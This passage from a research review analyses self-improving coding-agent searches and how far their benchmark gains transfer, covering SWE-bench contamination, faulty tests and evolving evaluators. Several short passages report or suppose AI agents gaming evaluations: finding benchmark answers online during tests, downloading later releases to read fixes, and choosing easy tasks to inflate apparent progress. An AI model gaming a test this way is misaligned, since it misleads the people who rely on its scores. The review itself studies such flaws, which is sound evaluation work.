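| Skips the validity checks | No | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The version that makes one change per round gained 21.7 points on Pro and nothing on Verified or Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed the same pattern, but in this case no Pro scores had guided the search. A large gain only on Pro is therefore not enough to show that a search has adapted to its selection tasks.

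The first agent's Pro score may have been easy to improve on. In the run that the paper examines most closely, ELITE began with seven separate changes to the first agent. One of these variants scored 3.3%, but the other six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. Six unrelated improvements are unlikely to have added at least 16.7 points each. They may have fixed the same defect in different ways, or the first agent's 60.0% may have been partly bad luck. In either case, the Pro gains of all three systems would be weaker evidence of the quality of the search than they appear to be.

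The best way to isolate the effect of the scores is to compare the two versions that pick one of seven variants, one using the model's judgement and the other using results on 30 Pro tasks. The version that used scores solved five more tasks on Pro, one more on Verified and one fewer on Polyglot. Each version was run only once, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, but it gives no sign that using scores harmed transfer. ELITE's advantage over both versions on the other benchmarks may come from merging several changes instead of picking one.

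Selecting variants without scores doesn't guarantee good transfer either. When the model chose between variants by comparing them in pairs, the final agent's solve rate on Polyglot was 18 percentage points lower than the first agent's.

Even full ELITE did well only with enough proposals. With three per round instead of seven, it averaged 67.3% on Verified and 61.3% on Polyglot over three runs, and the Polyglot score was below the first agent's. With nine, it reached 88.9% on Pro but did slightly worse than with seven on the other two benchmarks. If the researchers chose seven after seeing these results, ELITE's transfer scores in the main comparison are probably a little too high.

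### A second model and a stronger start

The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen-3.7-Plus, running ELITE three times and the other systems once each.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% (+16.7) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 50.0% (0.0) |
| HGM | 48.3% (+15.0) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 58.0% (+8.0) |
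| ELITE | 45.6% (+12.3) | 56.7% (+8.7) | 61.3% (+11.3) |

ELITE again did best on the benchmarks that were new to all three systems, but its lead over HGM was less than two tasks on each. HGM's gains on these benchmarks were about half its gain on Pro. So with this model, a search guided by Pro scores may well have found some changes that also helped on other benchmarks.

The researchers also swapped the scaffolds between the two models. When Qwen ran the scaffolds evolved with DeepSeek, ELITE's scored highest on all three benchmarks. When DeepSeek ran those evolved with Qwen, ELITE's came first or second on each. These tests change the model as well as the tasks, and suggest that ELITE's advantage does not depend entirely on one model.

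These runs all started from a simple agent. In another run, ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Over ten rounds, the agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot.

The final agent solved 128 of the 160 tasks, and the original solved 114. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, they differ by a little under two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real, although it comes from a single run. The gain matters more than a similar gain from a weaker starting agent. But the other two systems were not run from the same starting point, so the result doesn't show that avoiding task scores caused the improvement.

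### From Polyglot to SWE-bench again

Liu and colleagues also tested HGM and their own system, MGM, on new benchmarks. Both searched on a subset of about 60 Polyglot tasks using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. HGM raised the score on those tasks from 50.8% to 77.9%, and MGM raised it to 93.2%.

MGM's final scaffold then solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark (93.3%). Its high score on the subset was therefore not limited to the tasks used in the search, unlike part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot.

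Liu and colleagues then ran the final scaffolds with the same model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repositories in nine languages other than Python.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| First scaffold | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| HGM's | 13.3% (−3.4) | 43.3% (+1.6) |
| MGM's | 26.7% (+10.0) | 55.0% (+13.3) |

HGM's scaffold solved two fewer tasks than the first scaffold on Pro and one more on Multilingual, even though it had gained 27 points on Polyglot. MGM's scaffold solved six more on Pro and eight more on Multilingual. Across the 120 tasks, MGM's gain is about 1.9 standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples. Each system's scaffold came from one search, so another search might produce one that transfers better or worse.

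MGM's result is another reason to doubt that selecting by score prevents transfer, because MGM selects variants by task score much as HGM does. The main difference is that MGM usually compares two logs before each change, whereas HGM relies on one failure, whose cause may be specific to that task. ELITE similarly compares several implementations before it writes a patch.

Comparing more evidence before each change might therefore produce changes that help on more tasks. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tests it directly. When Liu and colleagues removed one or the other of MGM's two kinds of comparison, its final score fell to 79.7% or 74.6%, but they measured this only on Polyglot. Running those weaker scaffolds on Pro and Multilingual would show whether the comparisons also matter for transfer.

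### Why the original result looks better

In the original experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot. In the ELITE experiment, the scaffolds that the same system evolved on Pro made no difference on Polyglot. Fifty tasks are too few to reliably detect a five-point gain, but a 15-point gain would probably have been visible in the average of three runs. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the different results.

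The first scaffolds in the two experiments were similar, and both could edit a file only by overwriting it, but the models were very different. With its first scaffold, o3-mini solved 14.2% of Polyglot, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64.0% of the 50 tasks in the later experiment.

A scaffold that prevents basic errors will help an older model on almost any coding task. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a newer model, makes few such errors, so the improvements still available may be more specific to one kind of work. This can't fully explain the results, however, because ELITE improved the Polyglot score with the same model and the same first agent.

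The length of the search may also matter. The best SWE-bench variant in the original run descended from one created at iteration 56, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made only about 25 modifications per run in the later experiment. A longer run might have found more changes that helped on other benchmarks, though it could also have adapted the agent further to the 60 Pro tasks.

The selection tasks also differed. The Pro tasks came from 11 repositories in several languages, while the original search used three Python projects. Greater variety should make it harder for a search to specialise in one project, but changes that help an agent finish a long job may be of little use on a short exercise.

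One inexpensive test could narrow down the explanation. Zhang and colleagues have published the patches that produced their best SWE-bench scaffold, so another group could run that scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 50 Polyglot tasks and compare it with ELITE's first agent. A large gain would suggest the original search found something the shorter searches on Pro missed. If there were no gain, the older model would be the more likely reason for the original result.

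## What a fixed set of tasks can and cannot support

For STOP, Zelikman and colleagues prove a general result about how many tasks are enough to ensure that a program's average score on them is close to its expected score on new tasks. But this result guarantees nothing for the five tasks in their main experiment. With benchmarks such as SWE-bench, it also matters which projects the tasks come from, whether the tests work, and whether the model has already seen the answers.

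### A bound for every possible improver

Lemma 1 of Zelikman and colleagues limits the gap between an improver's meta-utility û on n tasks and its expected utility ū over the whole task distribution. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the distribution, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that programs are strings of characters from an alphabet Σ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every improver I of up to l characters satisfies

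|û(I) − ū(I)| < ε, where ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. The proof has two steps:

1. Take a single improver, fixed before anyone draws the tasks. Its n scores are independent, so by a Chernoff bound, their average misses the expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With the ε above, this equals 2δ²/|Σ|^(2l), which is at most δ/|Σ|^(l+1).
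2. There are fewer than |Σ|^(l+1) strings of up to l characters. Adding up the failure probabilities for all of them therefore gives at most δ.

Because of the second step, the bound also holds for the improver that the search chooses, even though that choice depends on the tasks. The expected utility of the improver with the highest meta-utility is within 2ε of that of the best improver available.

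For a short improver of 1,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 symbols and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 4,608. With five tasks, ε is √(4,608/5), or about 30, but no gap can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative only above about 4,600 tasks, and ε = 0.1 takes about 460,000. The parity experiment used about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round for five tasks. At that rate, one round with 460,000 tasks would take about 280 million calls.

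The number is so large because the guarantee covers every program at once, including programs that contain the answers to these tasks. For one improver chosen in advance, the first step alone gives ε = 0.1 with only 185 tasks. This is a good argument for held-out tasks, because a test on new tasks only has to measure the program the search returned, however many it tried.

The true gap may be small even though the bound is 30. The search tries a tiny fraction of the programs that the lemma covers, and GPT-4 rewrites the improver without seeing the tasks. The lemma therefore doesn't establish that STOP overfitted or that the gap is small.

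The five tasks in the parity experiment are also copies of one task, so they count as only one programming problem. They are a fair sample only of a distribution that contains nothing but that task, so the lemma applies only to that task.

Even a tight bound covers only new tasks from the same distribution. With 460,000 Python bug reports, one could estimate the score on further Python bug reports from the same source, but the lemma would not guarantee anything about the score on Java tasks.

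### Three projects out of twelve

The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection of SWE-bench tasks is narrow. Zhang and colleagues name all 200 tasks, which come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Django supplies 153 (76.5%), the documentation generator Sphinx 25 (12.5%), and the astronomy library Astropy 22 (11%). The nine missing projects include SymPy, which does symbolic mathematics, and Pylint, which checks Python code for errors.

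The list doesn't look like a random sample either. Fifty of the first 60 tasks are based on SWE-bench-verified-mini. Zhang and colleagues describe this subset as designed to be representative, but it covers only Django and Sphinx. The remaining 140 tasks are in alphabetical order, with all the Astropy tasks first and then Django tasks up to number 14855. They were probably the first 140 unused entries in an alphabetical list. A random draw would almost certainly have included more projects.

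This adds uncertainty that the usual standard error leaves out. Suppose the gain from a new scaffold varies between projects with a standard deviation of 10 points. With the shares above, the choice of projects alone gives the average gain a standard error of 7.8 points as an estimate for projects in general. The limited number of tasks adds a separate standard error of 4.5 points. More Django tasks would reduce the 4.5 points but not the 7.8. Spreading the same 200 tasks evenly over 12 projects would reduce the 7.8 points to 2.9.

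### Faulty, memorised and solved tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks include the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demand details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for a Pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
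- In 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. The human fix for one SymPy task resolved three issues, and the task describes only one of them.
- The other seven have various other faults.

So at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty, and the audit did not cover the remaining 362 tasks.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the human-written fix or exact wording from the task description. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened overall.

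All four tasks in its contamination examples are among the 200 that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't ask for. While solving that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

These models are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the examples don't show that the Darwin Gödel Machine's model remembered any fixes. But the problem predates the newest models. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the paths of relevant files up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and at most 53% of the time elsewhere. It also cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that for about a third of successful patches, the issue text or comments contained the solution, so a model could copy it without remembering anything.

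The best scores on Verified have since come close to the maximum. They rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. By September 2026, the top score was 97.0% and the third-best was 96.2%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

A score of 97.0% leaves 15 tasks unsolved, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these may have been easier than the reviewers thought, since a model can sometimes guess a function name from the project's conventions. The model likely solved others from memory.

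OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon needed repairs too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 public tasks. Frontier systems now solve almost all the tasks in the new version, though a separate set of hard tasks can still distinguish between them. The new version prevents agents from looking up solutions during a test, but it can't stop a model from using solutions it learned in training.

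### Which comparisons the flaws damage

A flaw that affects two scaffolds equally does limited harm to a comparison between them. If 16% of the tasks reject every correct solution, both scaffolds fail those tasks, and a 36-point gain on the sound tasks appears as a gain of about 30. Tasks that the model solves from memory with either scaffold also make the gain look smaller. In both cases, the better scaffold still scores higher. Such flaws do more harm to claims based on the score itself, such as the claim that an agent can fix half of all real bugs.

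Comparing variants becomes misleading when only the selected variant benefits from a flaw in the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that find benchmark answers on the web during a test, which can inflate scores even if the model never saw the answers in training. A search over variants could therefore favour one simply because it had added a web-search tool.

According to the command-line tool's description, the model in the Darwin Gödel Machine has no internet access but can install common Python packages from a mirror. If the test environment allows this, a variant working on a Django task could download a later release of Django and read the fix there. None of the six patches that produced the best variant adds such a step, but the model could still try it with any scaffold.

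Memorised fixes can also help one scaffold more than another. A model may have memorised the right change to a long file but fail to make it with a tool that overwrites the whole file. With a better editing tool, it can make the change and pass the test. The tool is a real improvement, but its measured value depends partly on the model having memorised the fix.

Comparisons between models are the most vulnerable to contamination, because models differ in their training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have gained more than o3-mini from the Darwin Gödel Machine's final scaffold partly because it had memorized some of the fixes. Polyglot is a useful second check because Zhang and colleagues consider it less likely than SWE-bench to be in the training data.

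A nearly solved benchmark leaves little room to measure improvement. A model that starts at 97% on SWE-bench Verified can solve at most 15 more tasks, and a selection set of 60 would contain only about two that it fails, which is too few for a search to rank variants reliably.

### How editing a scaffold differs from fixing bugs

Even with repaired tests, a variant's score on fixing reported bugs might not predict how well it will modify itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that it does, but editing a scaffold differs from most benchmark tasks, even when the agent is told what to change.

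SWE-bench's repositories are much larger than the agent's own code, which has one main file and a few folders of tools and helper functions. Much of the work in these large repositories is finding the right place to edit, so getting better at searching them could raise a variant's score without doing much for its ability to modify itself.

A bug fix counts as correct if the hidden tests pass, but a change to the scaffold can do exactly what the ticket asks and still make the agent worse, because the change's value depends on how the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues note that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

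Mistakes have different consequences too. A broken patch to Django costs one task. A broken patch to the scaffold can cost the whole variant.

The run itself could supply a more relevant set of tasks. Each working variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine comes with a ticket and a patch, much like a SWE-bench task, and some patches include tests. A later variant could receive the same tickets with the original code, and its score would be the share of tickets it implements without breaking the agent.

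One run would supply at most 41 such tasks, and they would test how well a variant carries out changes but not how well it chooses them. Still, they would measure the skill that the parent uses in each round.

### Fresh and rotating tasks

Using each task only once is the most direct way to stop a search from adapting to its tasks. Zelikman and colleagues describe a version of the meta-utility that draws a new random task each time it scores an improver. Each score is then an unbiased estimate of the expected utility, but a search that needs n scores also needs n independent tasks.

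Testing each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 41 working variants on a new set of 60 tasks would take 2,460 tasks, and even the original SWE-bench has only 2,294. Variants would also no longer attempt the same tasks, so some would score higher just because they got easier ones.

Changing the whole task set a few times during a run takes fewer resources, but it makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Suppose variant A solves 50% of the first set and a later variant, B, solves 48% of the second. B seems slightly worse, but if A would solve only 40% of the second set, B is eight points better. B's lower score could mean that B is weaker or that the second set is harder, and the only way to tell is to run A on the second set.

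Re-running every stored variant after a change would solve this. At $350 per 60 tasks, re-running the first agent and the 41 working variants from the SWE-bench run would cost about $14,700, two-thirds of the cost of the whole run. At the Polyglot price of $5 per 60 tasks, re-running the same number of agents would cost $210. Re-running only the leading variants would be cheaper but would leave the others with outdated scores.

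Someone also has to keep producing new tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that the only lasting protection against contamination is to keep building tests from material that appeared after a model's training data ended. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses programming contests, was updated quarterly until its last public set, which covers July to September 2025. Anyone who wants to test 2026 models on it without contamination has to collect problems from newer contests themselves. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

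### Changing the tasks as the agent improves

Fresh tasks address memorisation, but if their difficulty stays the same, they will eventually become too easy for an improving agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest developing the tasks alongside the agent, but leave this to future work.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) tests a simple version of this idea outside ordinary programming tasks. Its agents write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, as in *Hyperagents*. One group of searches used the same walking task throughout, while the other began with that task and later added an obstacle that grew larger. The held-out test was jumping, which neither group had practised.

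The searches with the obstacle averaged 0.365 on the jumping test, compared with 0.306 for those without it, and used 11% more tokens. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without it. If the obstacle made no difference, a split this favourable would still occur about two times in nine, so the result is encouraging but weak. People designed the obstacle, and an agent that chose its own tasks could make its progress look faster by choosing easy ones.

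### Changing the evaluator but keeping the ground truth

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which first appeared in June 2026, is designed mainly to improve the evaluators during the search. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patch can pass the tests and still be insecure. A learned reviewer can check for security, but if the agents and their reviewer change together, both could drift towards patches that are no better.

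The system builds on HGM and its method of scoring variants by their descendants. In the coding experiments, each variant contains a coder, a code reviewer and a meta agent that edits them both. The search then works as follows:

1. For a fixed period, one frozen reviewer grades every coder's patches. The benchmark's own tests also count towards the coder's score.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of patches that are already labelled as accepted or rejected.
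3. At the end of the period, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the test results and gradually re-scores stored work with the new reviewer.

The third step uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a beta distribution. Suppose the current reviewer judged 40 of 50 patches correctly and a challenger judged 9 of 10 correctly. The challenger's raw accuracy is higher, but its cautious estimate is 64% and the current reviewer's is 69%, so the current reviewer stays.

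The periods get longer as the search goes on, which limits the amount of re-scoring. If a search runs 1,000 evaluations and replacements are possible after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, re-scoring all earlier work at each replacement would take at most about 1,000 extra evaluations. Re-scoring it after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original software engineering tasks, using GPT-6 Astra. They compared it with a search that used a fixed evaluator. Both searches ran the coder at low reasoning effort, and they then also tested the final scaffolds at higher settings.

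| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold (mini-SWE-agent) | Fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The new system did best on held-out tasks at every setting. However, each search ran only once, and the scores of both searches all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 28. If the held-out set has only 28 tasks, the new system beat the fixed-evaluator search by just one or two tasks at each setting.

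On Polyglot, the new system solved 71.7% of the held-out tasks and the fixed-evaluator search solved 69.9%, a difference of at most four tasks. The new system also used fewer tokens. The coding results are therefore better evidence that an evolving reviewer does no harm than that it produces much better coding agents.

### When scores from different periods are comparable

The coder's test results and the reviewer's accuracy on the anchor are comparable throughout the run because the tests and the anchor never change. Scores a reviewer assigns are comparable only within the period when that reviewer was in use.

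In an experiment on writing scientific papers, four AI reviewers judged papers by one of the evolved writers and accepted 2%, 29%, 43% and 81% of them. Replacing the most lenient reviewer with the one that accepted 29% would lower the writer's score by 52 percentage points, even though the writer had not changed. A change in scores across such a replacement would therefore be weak evidence of whether the writer had improved.

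Some agents, such as this paper-writing agent, have no fixed test, so Iacob and colleagues choose a winner from each period and compare the winners afterwards using the same judges. The judges included a reviewer from the system's own search. Excluding that reviewer, the average acceptance rate was 42% for the evolved writer and 26% for a writer from a fixed-evaluator search of similar cost. The evolved writer's advantage therefore does not depend on that reviewer, but no human judged the papers.

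In proof writing, the best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a human-designed system at 4.07. That lead depended on including a grader that had evolved in the same search as the prover. Without that grader, the prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

The anchor keeps reviewers from getting much worse at what it measures, but it can miss other faults. In the paper-writing experiments, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The new system corrected this bias by also rewarding reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds of paper similarly, but its accuracy on the labelled papers was 80%, lower than the more lenient reviewer's. In a separate account of the work, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed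 anchor limits the evaluation to what the labelled examples can measure.

Like any other task set, the anchor can also become less reliable with repeated use. Every replacement depends on the same labelled examples, so a long search could select reviewers that do better on those examples than on others. Testing the final reviewer on labelled patches not used in the search would reveal this. Adding new labelled patches during the search would help prevent it, but the system would then have to retest the current reviewer on the new set before comparing it with any challenger.
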